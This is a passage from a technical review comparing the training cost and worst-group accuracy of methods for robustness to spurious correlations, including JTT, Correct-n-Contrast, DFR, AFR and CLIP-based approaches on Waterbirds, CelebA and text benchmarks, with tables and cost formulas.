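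The second reason should matter much more, yet the measured ratio averages about 3.05, while the formula's four estimates in the table average 4.1. The timed runs had 360, 51, 7 and 7 epochs, exactly the sums of T and K in the table, so early stopping doesn't explain the gap. The timings also covered a fifth dataset, of chest X-rays, with 150 epochs. If the average gives each dataset equal weight, including a fifth estimate couldn't lower the mean to 3.05, because the first four already add up to more than five times 3.05.

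The averaging method could explain some of the difference. Dividing JTT's total hours by ERM's would give more weight to the slowest datasets, and if those are the text datasets, the ratio would be closer to two or three.

The length of the ERM baseline is another possible explanation. Qiu and colleagues don't list ERM epochs with their timings, but the ordinary networks they trained for their own method ran for 50 epochs on Waterbirds, 20 on CelebA, 5 on MultiNLI, 3 on CivilComments and 100 on the X-rays. Dividing JTT's epochs by these gives ratios of 7.2, 2.6, 1.4, 2.3 and 1.5, with a mean of 3.0. That is almost exactly the measured figure, but the calculation leaves out JTT's repeated examples. The match may be a coincidence, but if it isn't, the 205% understates the time those examples add.

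Garg and colleagues measured a far longer time on newer hardware, with JTT taking 567 minutes (nearly nine and a half hours) on 4,795 Waterbirds images using one Nvidia H100. The table gives their times in minutes for JTT, CnC, GEORGE and deep feature reweighting (DFR), which trains an ordinary network and then refits only its last layer.

| | JTT | CnC | GEORGE | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 567.4 | 29.2 | 112.9 | 19.7 |
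| ISIC skin lesions | – | 251.8 | 130.3 | 64.6 |
| Digits with few eights | 23.5 | 13.5 | 16.1 | 3.1 |
| Colored MNIST | 5.4 | 61.7 | 19.1 | – |

Garg and colleagues attribute the 567 minutes to an upweighting factor of 50. They also describe the timed settings as the published ones, but the published factor for Waterbirds is 100. The formula gives 3.8 ERM runs with a factor of 50 and 6.5 with a factor of 100. If the timed run did use 50, the published settings would take about 16 hours on the same GPU.

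The paper doesn't report a separate time for ERM, but its times for DFR and GEORGE each give an estimate. Refitting the last layer in DFR takes almost no time, so nearly all of its 19.7 minutes on Waterbirds is ERM training. GEORGE takes roughly twice as long as its own ERM stage, which implies about 56 minutes for that stage. JTT therefore took either 29 or 10 times as long as ERM, depending on which ERM run is the baseline. The two estimates agree much better on the skin lesion photographs, where both are about 65 minutes.

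Which of the two methods is faster also depends on the dataset. JTT took 19 times as long as CnC on Waterbirds, while CnC took 11 times as long as JTT on Colored MNIST. CnC is therefore not the least scalable method on every dataset, although Qiu and colleagues call it that in their comparison.

### Where Correct-n-Contrast spends its time

Zhang and colleagues report the time for each of CnC's two stages. They used an Nvidia P100 for the image datasets and a V100 for CivilComments-WILDS, both older and slower than the H100. The text of their appendix describes the second-stage time as the time for one epoch, but the table's caption calls it total training time. The caption is probably right, because 15 epochs on CelebA at 32.2 hours each would have taken about 20 days.

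The last two columns estimate how long a full ERM run would take on the same GPU. On Waterbirds and CelebA, CnC's first model trains for as many epochs as ERM, so the estimate uses its training time directly. On Colored MNIST and CivilComments-WILDS, the first model stops early, so the estimate scales its time up to a full run. That is 20 epochs on Colored MNIST, which Zhang and colleagues used for the other methods, and five on CivilComments-WILDS, which Liu and colleagues used.

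| | First model | Second model | Total | Full ERM run (estimate) | CnC relative to ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 2 min | 1.2 h | 1.2 h | 8 min | 9 |
| Waterbirds | 1.5 h | 1.8 h | 3.3 h | 1.5 h | 2.2 |
| CelebA | 3 h | 32.2 h | 35.2 h | 3 h | 11.7 |
| CivilComments-WILDS | 3.1 h | 37.6 h | 40.7 h | 7.8 h | 5.3 |

Qiu and colleagues write that the Correct-n-Contrast paper reports ten times the training time of ERM on multiple datasets. The hours above support a ratio near ten on CelebA and Colored MNIST, but the ratio is much lower on the other two datasets. The choice of baseline can change the ratio just as much. On Waterbirds, CnC would take 13 times as long as ERM, instead of 2.2 times, if the baseline were a 50-epoch ERM run.

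Qiu and colleagues found that CnC had an average overhead of 550%, or 6.5 times the training time of ERM. The three estimates above, for the datasets that both they and Zhang and colleagues used, average 6.4 times. The agreement may be partly luck, because Qiu and colleagues took CnC's training hours from Zhang and colleagues but measured JTT and their own method on a different GPU.

The contrastive stage accounts for more than 90% of CnC's time on every dataset except Waterbirds, because many images have to go through the network for each anchor. Computing the loss takes little work by comparison. With 17 positives and 17 negatives, each anchor needs 34 dot products of 2,048 numbers, or about 70,000 multiplications, whereas passing a single image through a ResNet-50 takes about four billion.

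An ERM epoch on Waterbirds processes each of the 4,795 images once and takes about 18 seconds on the P100. A CnC epoch builds a batch of 68 images around each anchor and takes about 22 minutes, so five CnC epochs take slightly longer than 300 ERM epochs. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that contrastive learning converges more slowly than ordinary supervised training. CnC still reached its best result in fewer epochs than the other methods on every dataset except CivilComments-WILDS.

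The second stage is shorter when the first model makes few errors, because new comparisons run out sooner. A positive has the same class as the anchor but a different first-model prediction, so in a two-class problem the first model must have misclassified one of them. On Waterbirds, the second stage takes 1.8 hours, compared with 1.5 for ERM, and the whole procedure takes more than twice as long as ERM. Zhang and colleagues cite the limited supply of comparisons to explain why CnC's training time on Waterbirds is similar to ERM's, a description that fits the second stage better than the whole procedure.

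If every training image served as an anchor once per epoch, the contrastive stage on Waterbirds would process roughly 1.63 million images (4,795 × 68 × 5), or 1.13 times as many as ERM. This is close to the measured ratio of 1.2, so the small number of training images is enough to explain the short run on this dataset. The same calculation for CelebA, with batches of 256 and 15 epochs, gives 77 times ERM's compute, but the measured ratio is only 10.7. If the second stage processed examples at the first model's speed, it ran about one batch per seven training images on CelebA and one per 26 comments on CivilComments-WILDS. Something must have limited the number of batches on these larger datasets, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the limit to the supply of suitable pairs.

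A first model that trains faster would help on Waterbirds but hardly at all on the larger datasets. Stopping it after 60 epochs, as JTT does, would save up to 1.2 of the 3.3 hours on Waterbirds, if the early-stopped model groups the images equally well. On CelebA, even cutting the first model's training time to zero would save only three of 35 hours. Zhang and colleagues suggest that choosing harder negatives could make the second stage more efficient, but they didn't test this.

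### The cost of a search

The figures so far are for one run with known settings. Finding those settings for a new dataset multiplies the compute. As Qiu and colleagues note, methods that refit only the last layer avoid most of this increase because they can reuse one trained network for every setting. The compute for the whole search stays close to that of a single run.

JTT's grid for Waterbirds combines three pairs of learning rate and weight decay with three stopping epochs (40, 50 and 60), giving nine combinations for each upweighting factor. Three factors, as on the text datasets, would give 27. The following estimate assumes factors of 20, 50 and 100 and uses the published error share throughout.

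The nine combinations need only three first-model runs. Saving copies of the network at epochs 40 and 50 of a 60-epoch run, as well as at the end, gives all three stopping epochs from one run. The upweighting factor has no effect on the first model, so the same copies work for every factor in the grid.

| | Without sharing | With saved copies |
|---|---|---|
| First-model runs | 27 | 3 |
| First-model epochs | 1,350 | 180 |
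| First-model cost, in ERM runs | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| Second-model cost, in ERM runs | 107.6 | 107.6 |
| Total, in ERM runs | 112.1 | 108.2 |

Saving copies cuts the first models' training time by 87% but the total by only about 3%, because the second models take much longer to train. At 1.5 hours per ERM run, the speed of Zhang and colleagues' P100 on Waterbirds, the search would take about 162 hours, or nearly a week. ERM's search over the same three pairs of learning rate and weight decay takes 4.5 hours. JTT's search therefore takes 36 times as long, mostly because it tries more settings.

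The true figure would probably be somewhat lower. At the highest learning rate in the grid, with the weakest weight decay, a first model may fit nearly all of its training data within 60 epochs. If so, there would be few misclassified examples to repeat, and the second run would take little more compute than ERM.

Sharing first models saves more compute on MultiNLI. Training a separate first model for each of the grid's 24 combinations would take as much compute as 7.2 ERM runs, while training two shared models for two epochs each, one for each optimiser, takes as much as 0.8. The 24 second models take as much as about 52 ERM runs, so sharing saves roughly a tenth of the total.

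Copies of a model saved during a longer run match separate, shorter runs exactly only if the learning rate doesn't depend on the planned length of the run. JTT's image models meet this condition because they use a constant learning rate. In its AdamW runs on text, the learning rate falls steadily until the end of training, so the first epoch of a run planned for two epochs differs from a run planned for one.

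CnC's search is different because Zhang and colleagues choose the first model by its own validation results, so every setting of the second stage can use the same one. The second stage still has 16 combinations of settings to try on CelebA, even with the number of batches per update fixed. At 32.2 hours each, they would take about 515 hours, or three weeks, on one GPU. The computing time CnC needs may also have limited the evidence for the method. Zhang and colleagues say they reported only one run on CivilComments-WILDS because of limited time and compute, although their table gives a standard deviation for that result.

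For comparison, Qiu and colleagues tried 165 settings of their last-layer method on Waterbirds. Once the network's features are stored, each setting takes less than a minute on standard hardware, so the whole search takes under three hours, plus one ordinary training run.

Second training runs use nearly all of JTT's compute, so the most effective way to save compute is to avoid starting bad ones. Checking the size and class mix of an error set takes seconds. On Waterbirds, rejecting a first-model setting that fails this check avoids three second-model training runs, which together use about as much compute as 12 ERM runs.

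### Weighting the loss instead of repeating examples

Instead of putting λ copies of each error in the training set, a program can keep one copy and multiply its loss by λ. Each epoch then has the same length as an ERM epoch, and the cost formula reduces to

$$\frac{\text{cost of JTT with weights}}{\text{cost of ERM}} = \frac{T + K}{K}$$

JTT would then take the equivalent of 1.2 ERM runs on Waterbirds, 1.02 on CelebA and 1.4 on the two text datasets. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) shows the effect on epoch length in a simpler setting, logistic regression on fixed features of the Waterbirds images. The models with a weighted loss trained for 50 epochs, the same as ERM, while models trained on a subset with equal groups needed 500 because each epoch had so few images.

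The two versions have the same objective but train the network differently. Training JTT's second model on Waterbirds for 300 epochs takes about 142,000 updates with copies and 22,500 with weights, the same number as ERM. Most of the saving therefore comes from doing fewer updates. Whether the extra updates are necessary would have to be tested, and Liu and colleagues report no comparison of the two versions.

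Weighting the errors instead of copying them also makes the updates noisier. A batch of 64 has only three or four errors, compared with about 54 when the errors are copied. Those few errors carry about 85% of the weight, and roughly 3% of batches have none. A standard formula for the effective number of examples, the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights, gives 355 for the whole dataset of 4,795, or about five per batch. Larger batches would reduce both the noise and the saving.

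Three details can also change the result:

- **The scale of the loss.** With a factor of 100 on Waterbirds, the weights average 6.3. If the program doesn't divide by this average, the weighted loss has the same effect as a learning rate 6.3 times higher, and weight decay becomes weaker relative to the loss.
- **Batch normalisation.** ResNet-50 rescales its internal values using averages over the current batch. With copies, those averages come mostly from misclassified images, while with weights they come mostly from landbirds on land.
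- **The meaning of λ.** Qiu and colleagues write JTT's objective with separate averages for the error set and the other examples. In that version, a factor of 100 gives the errors 99% of the total weight instead of 85%. The equivalent of Liu and colleagues' 100 would be about 5.7.

Another option is to draw examples at random, with each error 100 times as likely to be drawn as a correctly classified example. This gives batches the same mix as copying the errors does, and the user can set the number of updates directly. Drawing 4,795 images per epoch would take the same compute per epoch as ERM and avoid the noise that large weights cause, but the model would still get 22,500 updates instead of 142,000.

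### Stopping the second run early

Early stopping can reduce the number of updates without fixing that number in advance, but it saves compute only if the run ends once validation accuracy has stopped improving for some number of epochs. Liu and colleagues use a form of early stopping, keeping the second model from the epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set, but choosing that epoch after a full run doesn't reduce the compute used.

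If the second run ends after s epochs, the cost becomes

$$\frac{T + s\big(1 + (\lambda - 1)\,e\big)}{K}$$

On Waterbirds with copies, about 48 epochs of the second run use as much compute as 300 epochs of ERM. Stopping the second run after 48 epochs would reduce JTT's total compute from 6.5 times that of the full ERM run to 1.2 times, and stopping after 100 epochs would reduce it to 2.3 times. A fair comparison would let ERM stop early too, which would raise these ratios again.

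Stopping early also changes the model, because it limits how much the network memorises the repeated images. This can help, and Alavi's low scores for JTT came from experiments that always kept the last epoch. But a run that ends too soon may miss a later improvement, and the signal for when to stop is unreliable. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* found that worst-group error on Waterbirds was unstable from one epoch to the next, and therefore averaged it over the last ten epochs. The Waterbirds validation set has about 133 waterbirds on land, so at 87% accuracy the standard error is about three points. A rule that stops at the first drop of that size could end the run by chance. Waiting for ten or twenty epochs without improvement is safer, but on Waterbirds it adds as much training as 0.2 to 0.4 ERM runs.

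## Finding the same examples without under-fitting or full retraining

Weighted losses and early stopping reduce the compute JTT's second run needs, but the user still has to train a second network and find the right stopping point for the first. Later methods avoid one or both of these steps. Some use an ordinarily trained network to find the minority examples, so there is no under-fitted model to tune. Others keep a trained network's features fixed and refit only its final layer, which removes the second full training run. Avoiding the under-fitted model mainly saves tuning, while removing the second run saves far more compute, since the first run accounts for only 3% of JTT's total on Waterbirds.

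### Ordinary training already learns the useful features

Refitting the last layer can work only if the rest of the network has learned what the birds look like. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tested this by training ResNet-50 networks on several versions of Waterbirds and then showing them birds on a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

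| Training images | Normal test images | Grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background always matches | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Grey background only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

With the usual 95% correlation, removing the background raises worst-group accuracy by 20 points, almost to the level of a network trained on balanced backgrounds. Even the network trained without any birds on the "wrong" background reaches 94%. These networks can recognise the birds, but they fail on normal images because they give the background too much weight.

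All of these networks started from ImageNet weights, so some of the bird features may come from pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained small networks from scratch on images made of two pictures, one above the other. The upper picture, a 0 or a 1, was the spurious attribute. The lower picture determined the label and was harder to classify: a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck.

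When the upper picture always matched the label, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A linear classifier fitted to the same networks' final features could still identify the lower picture well for digits and clothes, but not for vehicles. When the upper picture matched 95% or 99% of the time, the classifier did almost as well as possible for all three. A network may therefore fail to learn a difficult feature if its training data contains no exceptions to the shortcut, but a few exceptions seem to be enough for it to learn the feature.

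### Refitting the last layer with group labels

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), the method that Kirichenko and colleagues built on this finding, has three steps:

1. Train a network by ordinary training (ERM).
2. Compute its features for a held-out set that has the same number of examples from every group.
3. Fit a logistic regression to those features and use it as the new last layer.

Refitting only the last layer of a two-class ResNet-50 changes about 4,100 of its roughly 25 million parameters. This can be enough on Waterbirds because the network's score for a class is roughly a bird score plus a background score. Suppose the bird is worth 1 point and the background 2. A waterbird on land then scores 1 − 2 = −1 for the correct class, and the network gets it wrong. If refitting changes the values to 2 and 0.5, the score becomes 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the network gets it right with the same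 features.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that refitting works much less well on images the network has already trained on than on held-out images. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, which introduced the similar method CROIS, offers a likely reason. In its plots of Waterbirds features, the minority groups are easier to tell apart from the majority groups when the network has not trained on the images. The network has memorised its own training images, so their features are a poor guide to how it represents new ones.

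CROIS refits the last layer with Group DRO instead of a logistic regression on balanced data. When Group DRO trained the whole network on Waterbirds, validation accuracy became unstable after about 100 epochs. A single layer has far fewer parameters that could memorise a small group.

Both methods depend on the features that reach the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks sometimes discard important attributes before then. They instead fit the classifier to selected features from all layers and report significantly higher worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

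### Automatic Feature Reweighting

DFR needs group labels on the data it uses for refitting. Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR), the last-layer method of Qiu and colleagues, replaces them with the network's own predictions:

1. Split the training set at random into 80% and 20%.
2. Train an ordinary network on the 80% until it converges.
3. Run it on the other 20% and record p, the probability it gives to each example's correct class.
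4. Refit the last layer on the 20%, giving more weight to examples with a low p.

Holding out a fifth of the images removes the need for under-fitting. A converged network has fitted the images it trained on, so its errors on them reveal almost nothing. It still fails on the minority groups in new images, and its errors on the held-out fifth show this just as errors on a test set would.

The weight of example i is

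$$\mu_i \;\propto\; \beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma p_i}$$

Here β is one divided by the number of held-out examples in the class, and γ sets how strongly AFR favours poorly predicted examples. With γ = 4.4, the exponential is 0.64 for a waterbird on land with p = 0.1 and 0.013 for a landbird on land with p = 0.99, a ratio of 50. Landbirds are 3.3 times as common as waterbirds, so the class factor β raises the ratio of the weights to about 166. At this γ, the four Waterbirds groups get 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, although their shares of the data range from 1% to 73%.

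JTT's weights jump from 1 to λ at the point where a prediction becomes wrong, while AFR's change smoothly. Within a class, the largest possible ratio between two AFR weights is e^γ, or 81 in this example. AFR computes the weights once and then minimises

$$\min_{\phi}\; \sum_i \mu_i\, \ell(x_i, y_i; \phi) \;+\; \lambda\,\lVert \phi - \hat\phi \rVert^2$$

where φ is the new last layer and φ̂ is the old one. Ordinary weight decay pulls weights towards zero, whereas this penalty pulls them towards their values after ERM. It limits how much accuracy the majority groups can lose, and it also limits overfitting, which is a real risk when the held-out fifth of Waterbirds contains only about 11 waterbirds on land. Removing the penalty lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.3 points on Waterbirds, 0.7 on CelebA and 2.3 on MultiNLI.

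### What AFR achieves

Qiu and colleagues compared AFR with published results for the other methods. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with average accuracy in brackets. In the chest X-ray dataset, the task is to detect pneumonia, and the spurious attribute is which of two collections the image came from.

| | JTT | CnC | AFR | DFR (trains on group labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.7 (93.3) | 88.5 (90.9) | 90.4 (94.2) | 92.9 (94.2) |
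| CelebA | 81.1 (88.0) | 88.8 (89.9) | 82.0 (91.3) | 88.3 (91.3) |
| MultiNLI | 72.6 (78.6) | – | 73.4 (81.4) | 74.7 (82.1) |
| CivilComments | 69.3 (91.1) | 68.9 (81.7) | 68.7 (89.8) | 70.1 (87.2) |
| Chest X-rays | 52.3 (64.2) | – | 56.0 (70.1) | 59.8 (64.2) |

AFR matches or beats JTT almost everywhere. On average, it takes 6% longer than ERM, including the time to compute the features, while JTT takes 205% longer and CnC 550% longer. AFR also loses less average accuracy than JTT on every dataset except CivilComments. On MultiNLI, its average is one point below ERM's.

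AFR's leads in worst-group accuracy are less certain. Tests against the next-best method gave p-values of 0.022 on Waterbirds, 0.07 on MultiNLI and 0.10 on the X-rays, so only the Waterbirds lead is significant at the 5% level. AFR's gain also looks smaller against the well-tuned baselines of Idrissi and colleagues. Their class reweighting scored 82.9% on CelebA, slightly above AFR. It scored 68.0% on MultiNLI, more than five points below AFR, so AFR's advantage there is more convincing.

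AFR still needs a value for γ, and the best one depends on the dataset. Qiu and colleagues ran it for 100 steps with no penalty and no early stopping, and found these worst-group accuracies:

| γ | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.3% | 75.9% |
| 2 | 76.2% | 81.1% |
| 4 | 84.4% | 72.1% |
| 8 | 84.1% | 61.0% |

Nearly every value of γ beats the published ERM scores of 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA, so a poor guess does much less harm than a poor stopping epoch does in JTT. But γ = 8, which is close to the best choice on Waterbirds, loses 20 points on CelebA. Other choices matter less. Splits from 50:50 to 90:10 gave between 88.8% and 90.4% on Waterbirds and between 80.9% and 84.2% on CelebA, and two other formulas for the weights scored within about a point of the exponential on Waterbirds.

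On Waterbirds, AFR came close to its best result when only about five validation images had group labels. DFR, which trains on the labelled images, did worse than ERM with so few. Five images are too few to measure accuracy on four groups, so almost any setting in the search range probably works on this dataset. DFR can outperform AFR when many labels are available, as it did on CelebA.

AFR also does little harm when there is no known spurious attribute. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy on the worst class was 89.3% with AFR and 89.6% with ERM.

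Wrong labels are more likely to cause trouble. On MultiNLI, Qiu and colleagues tried values of γ from 100 to 100,000. Even at 100, an example with p = 0.1 gets about 1/22,000 the weight of one with p = 0, so the refit depends almost entirely on examples that the network gets confidently wrong, which are likely to include mislabelled ones. Their experiments don't include label noise, but SELF, which also refits the last layer on high-loss errors, failed almost completely on Waterbirds when 10% of the labels were wrong.

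### The limit on CelebA

AFR's worst-group accuracy on CelebA is almost seven points below CnC's. The difficulty is that the network does badly on both blond groups, but blond women outnumber blond men by more than 16 to 1. A low γ gives blond men too little weight, while a high γ gives blond women so much that accuracy on non-blond women drops.

A better weighting formula might not help. Any weight that depends only on the label and the predicted probability p is the same for a blond man and a blond woman with the same p. The men's total weight can therefore equal the women's only if blond men are at least as numerous as blond women in some range of p. If the held-out fifth had the error rates that Liu and colleagues found for ERM on the test set, the network would misclassify about 146 blond men and 499 blond women. Spreading all of the blond weight evenly over these errors would still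 give the women 77% of it.

Qiu and colleagues trained a small neural network to find a better weighting. The network took the ERM model's predicted probabilities and the true label and output a weight. Its loss was the average distance of the four groups' total weights from one quarter. It never balanced the groups on CelebA. The functions it learned were close to exponentials in p, which suggests that AFR's formula is about as good as these inputs allow.

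The experiment is evidence but not proof, because it used only one trained network, and another first model might separate the groups better. Balanced weights would also close only part of the gap. When Qiu and colleagues balanced the held-out set using the true groups, refitting the last layer reached 86%, compared with 88.8% for CnC.

CnC has more information, because its clusters can separate blond men from blond women even where the predictions don't. It also retrains the encoder, which may explain the rest of the difference.

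### Working from frozen image–text models

A large pretrained model can remove the need for even one full training run, but its fixed features do not guarantee good results on minority groups. Zhang and Ré trained an ordinary linear classifier on the features of CLIP's ResNet-50 version, and the classifier's worst-group accuracy was 7.9% on Waterbirds and 11.9% on CelebA. It did far worse than CLIP's own text-based classification because it learned the spurious correlation from the training data.

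Zhang and Ré's contrastive adapters reached 83.7% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA with the same features. For comparison, they also ran a version of DFR that balanced the data using CLIP's correct and incorrect predictions instead of group labels. The better of its two variants scored 63.9% on Waterbirds and 89.6% on CelebA. Balancing therefore explains almost all of the improvement on CelebA, while the adapter and its contrastive loss add about 20 points on Waterbirds.

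Adapters also need little data. With 100 Waterbirds training images, they beat Spread Spurious Attribute, which trains a full ResNet-50, by 42.6 points. Contrastive adapters are less useful when there is no strong spurious correlation. On two such datasets, an adapter trained with ordinary cross-entropy beat the contrastive one by about eight points. Zhang and Ré add that no adapter can recover information missing from the fixed features, and the features may lack that information when the images are very different from CLIP's training data.

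Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, also keep CLIP fixed, but they find the minority examples differently. They make the first classifier biased by removing information about the class. CLIP's text encoder turns the phrases "a photo of a waterbird" and "a photo of a landbird" into two vectors, which form the rows of a matrix Z. Multiplying an image's features by

$$\Pi = I - Z^\top (ZZ^\top)^{-1} Z$$

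removes everything that lies along those two vectors. A linear classifier trained on what remains has less information about the bird, so it relies more on the background. This first classifier also corrects for how common each class is, which should keep the rare class from dominating its errors as it does in JTT's error sets.

Zhu and colleagues compared the examples that three methods select on Waterbirds with CLIP's ResNet-50:

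| | Recall of the worst group | Precision for the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive adapters | 46.4% | 15.6% |
| JTT | 78.6% | 24.1% |
| Project-Probe-Aggregate | 80.4% | 44.3% |

The second step divides each class into correctly and incorrectly classified examples, then trains a linear classifier to predict which of these inferred groups an image belongs to. During training, it adds a multiple of the logarithm of each group's frequency to that group's score. If the inferred groups matched the real ones and the multiple were one, this would add about 4.1 points more to the score for landbirds on land than to the score for waterbirds on land, so the classifier would not need to learn weights that favour the common group. The method leaves out these additions at test time.

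The last step sums the groups' weights within each class to give an ordinary two-class classifier. The procedure trains less than 0.01% as many parameters as CLIP has. Zhu and colleagues report a higher average worst-group accuracy than earlier methods that use no group labels in training. A perfect error set dilutes the rare class in JTT, but more precise selection should not do so here, because this method balances the inferred groups within both classes.

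### Uncertainty and blurred images

Evidential Alignment refits the classifier using a measure of the network's uncertainty. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, train the first network to output an amount of evidence e_k ≥ 0 for each of K classes. The evidence defines a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible class probabilities. The uncertainty is

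$$u = \frac{K}{\sum_{k}(e_k + 1)}$$

With two classes, evidence of 8 and 0 gives u = 0.2, and evidence of 0.5 for each gives u = 0.67. The second stage refits on a calibration set, sampling the classes equally. It weights correctly classified examples by 1 and misclassified ones by u.

Under the formula as written, u is never more than 1, so a misclassified example cannot get more weight than a correctly classified one, even though Ye and colleagues describe this as upweighting the misclassified examples. The formula does give more weight to uncertain errors than to confident ones, the reverse of AFR, and that might protect it from wrong labels. Ye and colleagues report significantly better results for minority groups on images and text.

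Kumar's method keeps the second full training run but doesn't need an under-fitted first model. A converged network classifies most images by a shared rule, such as labelling any bird on water a waterbird, and memorises the exceptions one by one. Its predictions on memorised images should be easier to disrupt, so the method blurs every training image, with a blur about a tenth of the image wide, and flags those whose predicted class changes. This takes two forward passes per image, or about two thirds of the compute of one training epoch, and doesn't require choosing a stopping epoch.

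On Waterbirds, blurring changed the prediction for 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, but for 7.3% and 3.5% of the two majority groups. Kumar then split each class by whether blurring had changed the prediction and retrained the network, drawing equally from the four resulting sets. At these rates, the two minority groups' combined share of the draws rises from 5% to about 22%.

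Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8% as a result, but the baseline was low. Idrissi and colleagues' tuned ERM scored 85.5% on the same benchmark without rebalancing. Kumar also tried only one strength of blur.

Combining the blur test with a last-layer refit would also remove the second training run, but it might not work well. The test flags training images that the network has memorised, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that refitting on training images works poorly.

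### Neural Classification Trees

The tree-shaped classifier of Garg and colleagues keeps the under-fitted first stage but shortens it to one to three epochs. Each class starts as one node. After the first stage, correctly classified examples move to an "easy" branch and misclassified ones to a "hard" branch. The network then learns to predict the branch as well as the class. A third stage can divide the branches again. At test time, the highest-scoring branch gives both the class and the kind of example the image is.

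On Waterbirds, 82% of landbirds on water went to the hard landbird branch and 74% of waterbirds on land went to the hard waterbird branch. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0% on Waterbirds and 86.1% on CelebA. The CelebA result is four points above AFR's, although this method uses no group labels, even for choosing its settings. It chooses them using the lowest accuracy among the branches it has found. This measure tracked true worst-group accuracy closely on Waterbirds and CelebA (rank correlations of 0.87 and 0.92), but only loosely on the digit dataset with few eights (0.43), where the first stage already classified many of the rare digits correctly.

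Garg and colleagues also tried training only the new classification layers and keeping the features fixed, but worst-group accuracy fell to 42.3% on Waterbirds and 45.2% on CelebA. DFR also keeps the features fixed, and it probably succeeds because it refits a network that has trained fully on the task. Here, the network had trained for only one epoch on Waterbirds, and on CelebA only its classification layers had trained. Although an under-fitted model can help find the minority examples, its features are a poor basis for the final classifier.

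### Replications and larger models

The size of the pretrained network affects how much last-layer retraining can help. In *A^2*, Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026) reran DFR on DINOv2, a family of vision models trained on unlabeled images, and compared it with an ordinary linear classifier on the same fixed features. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for the smallest and largest models, which have 21 million and 1.1 billion parameters.

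| | Waterbirds | Spawrious (M2M Hard) | MetaShift, cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, linear classifier | 72.7 | 25.0 | 56.0 |
| Small model, DFR | 90.4 | 49.9 | 54.5 |
| Large model, linear classifier | 92.8 | 52.4 | 76.8 |
| Large model, DFR | 96.4 | 73.9 | 74.2 |

On Waterbirds, using the larger model raises the ordinary classifier's score by 20 points, more than DFR adds to the small one. The resulting 92.8% is higher than AFR's score with a ResNet-50 and requires no group labels or reweighting. Waterbirds is therefore no longer a demanding test for anyone who can use such a model. Spawrious remains difficult, since DFR adds more than 21 points there even with the large model. On MetaShift, DFR is slightly worse than the ordinary classifier at both model sizes.

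A model's size alone doesn't guarantee this. In Zhang and Ré's experiments, a linear classifier on CLIP's large ViT-L/14 model scored 65.9% on Waterbirds and only 28.3% on CelebA. Contrastive adapters raised these scores to 86.9% and 84.6%.

Most of these results also depend on validation data with plenty of minority examples. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested DFR and Group DRO with little data and a very strong correlation that was also present in the validation set. Methods that use explanations of the model's decisions generally did better than either. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation was the most consistent. It adds edited training images that break the correlation.

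Delzer and Bender note that people often can't label the groups by hand, and that the automatic labelling tool they tried struggled with complex features and very small groups. Choosing settings also became unreliable because the validation set had so few minority examples. They did not test JTT, CnC or AFR, but settings for all three are normally chosen by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, so the same problem would arise.

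### Choosing a method

The costs below are approximate, and "ERM run" means one ordinary training run of the full network.

| Method | Group labels needed | What it trains after the first model | Cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Feature Reweighting | On the held-out data used for refitting | Last layer | About one ERM run | Very few labelled minority examples, or useful features lost before the last layer |
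| Independent splits (CROIS) | On the split used for refitting | Last layer, with Group DRO | About one ERM run | Very few labelled minority examples |
| Automatic Feature Reweighting | Only to choose settings | Last layer | 1.06 ERM runs | Predictions that don't separate the groups, as on CelebA; probably wrong labels |
| Contrastive adapters | Only to choose settings | Two-layer network on fixed CLIP features | No ERM run; about 1% of a ResNet-50's parameters | Images unlike CLIP's training data; less useful without a spurious correlation |
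| Project-Probe-Aggregate | None for training | Linear classifier on fixed CLIP features | No ERM run; under 0.01% of CLIP's parameters | Probably classes that CLIP's text encoder represents poorly |
| Evidential Alignment | None for training | Classifier | Probably little more than one ERM run | Confident errors, which get little weight |
| Neural Classification Trees | None | Whole network | 28 minutes on Waterbirds and 42 on CelebA, compared with 20 and 148 for DFR | Minority groups that the first stage learns easily |
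| Perturbation sensitivity | None | Whole network | About two ERM runs | Unknown beyond Waterbirds; misses about 30% of minority images there |
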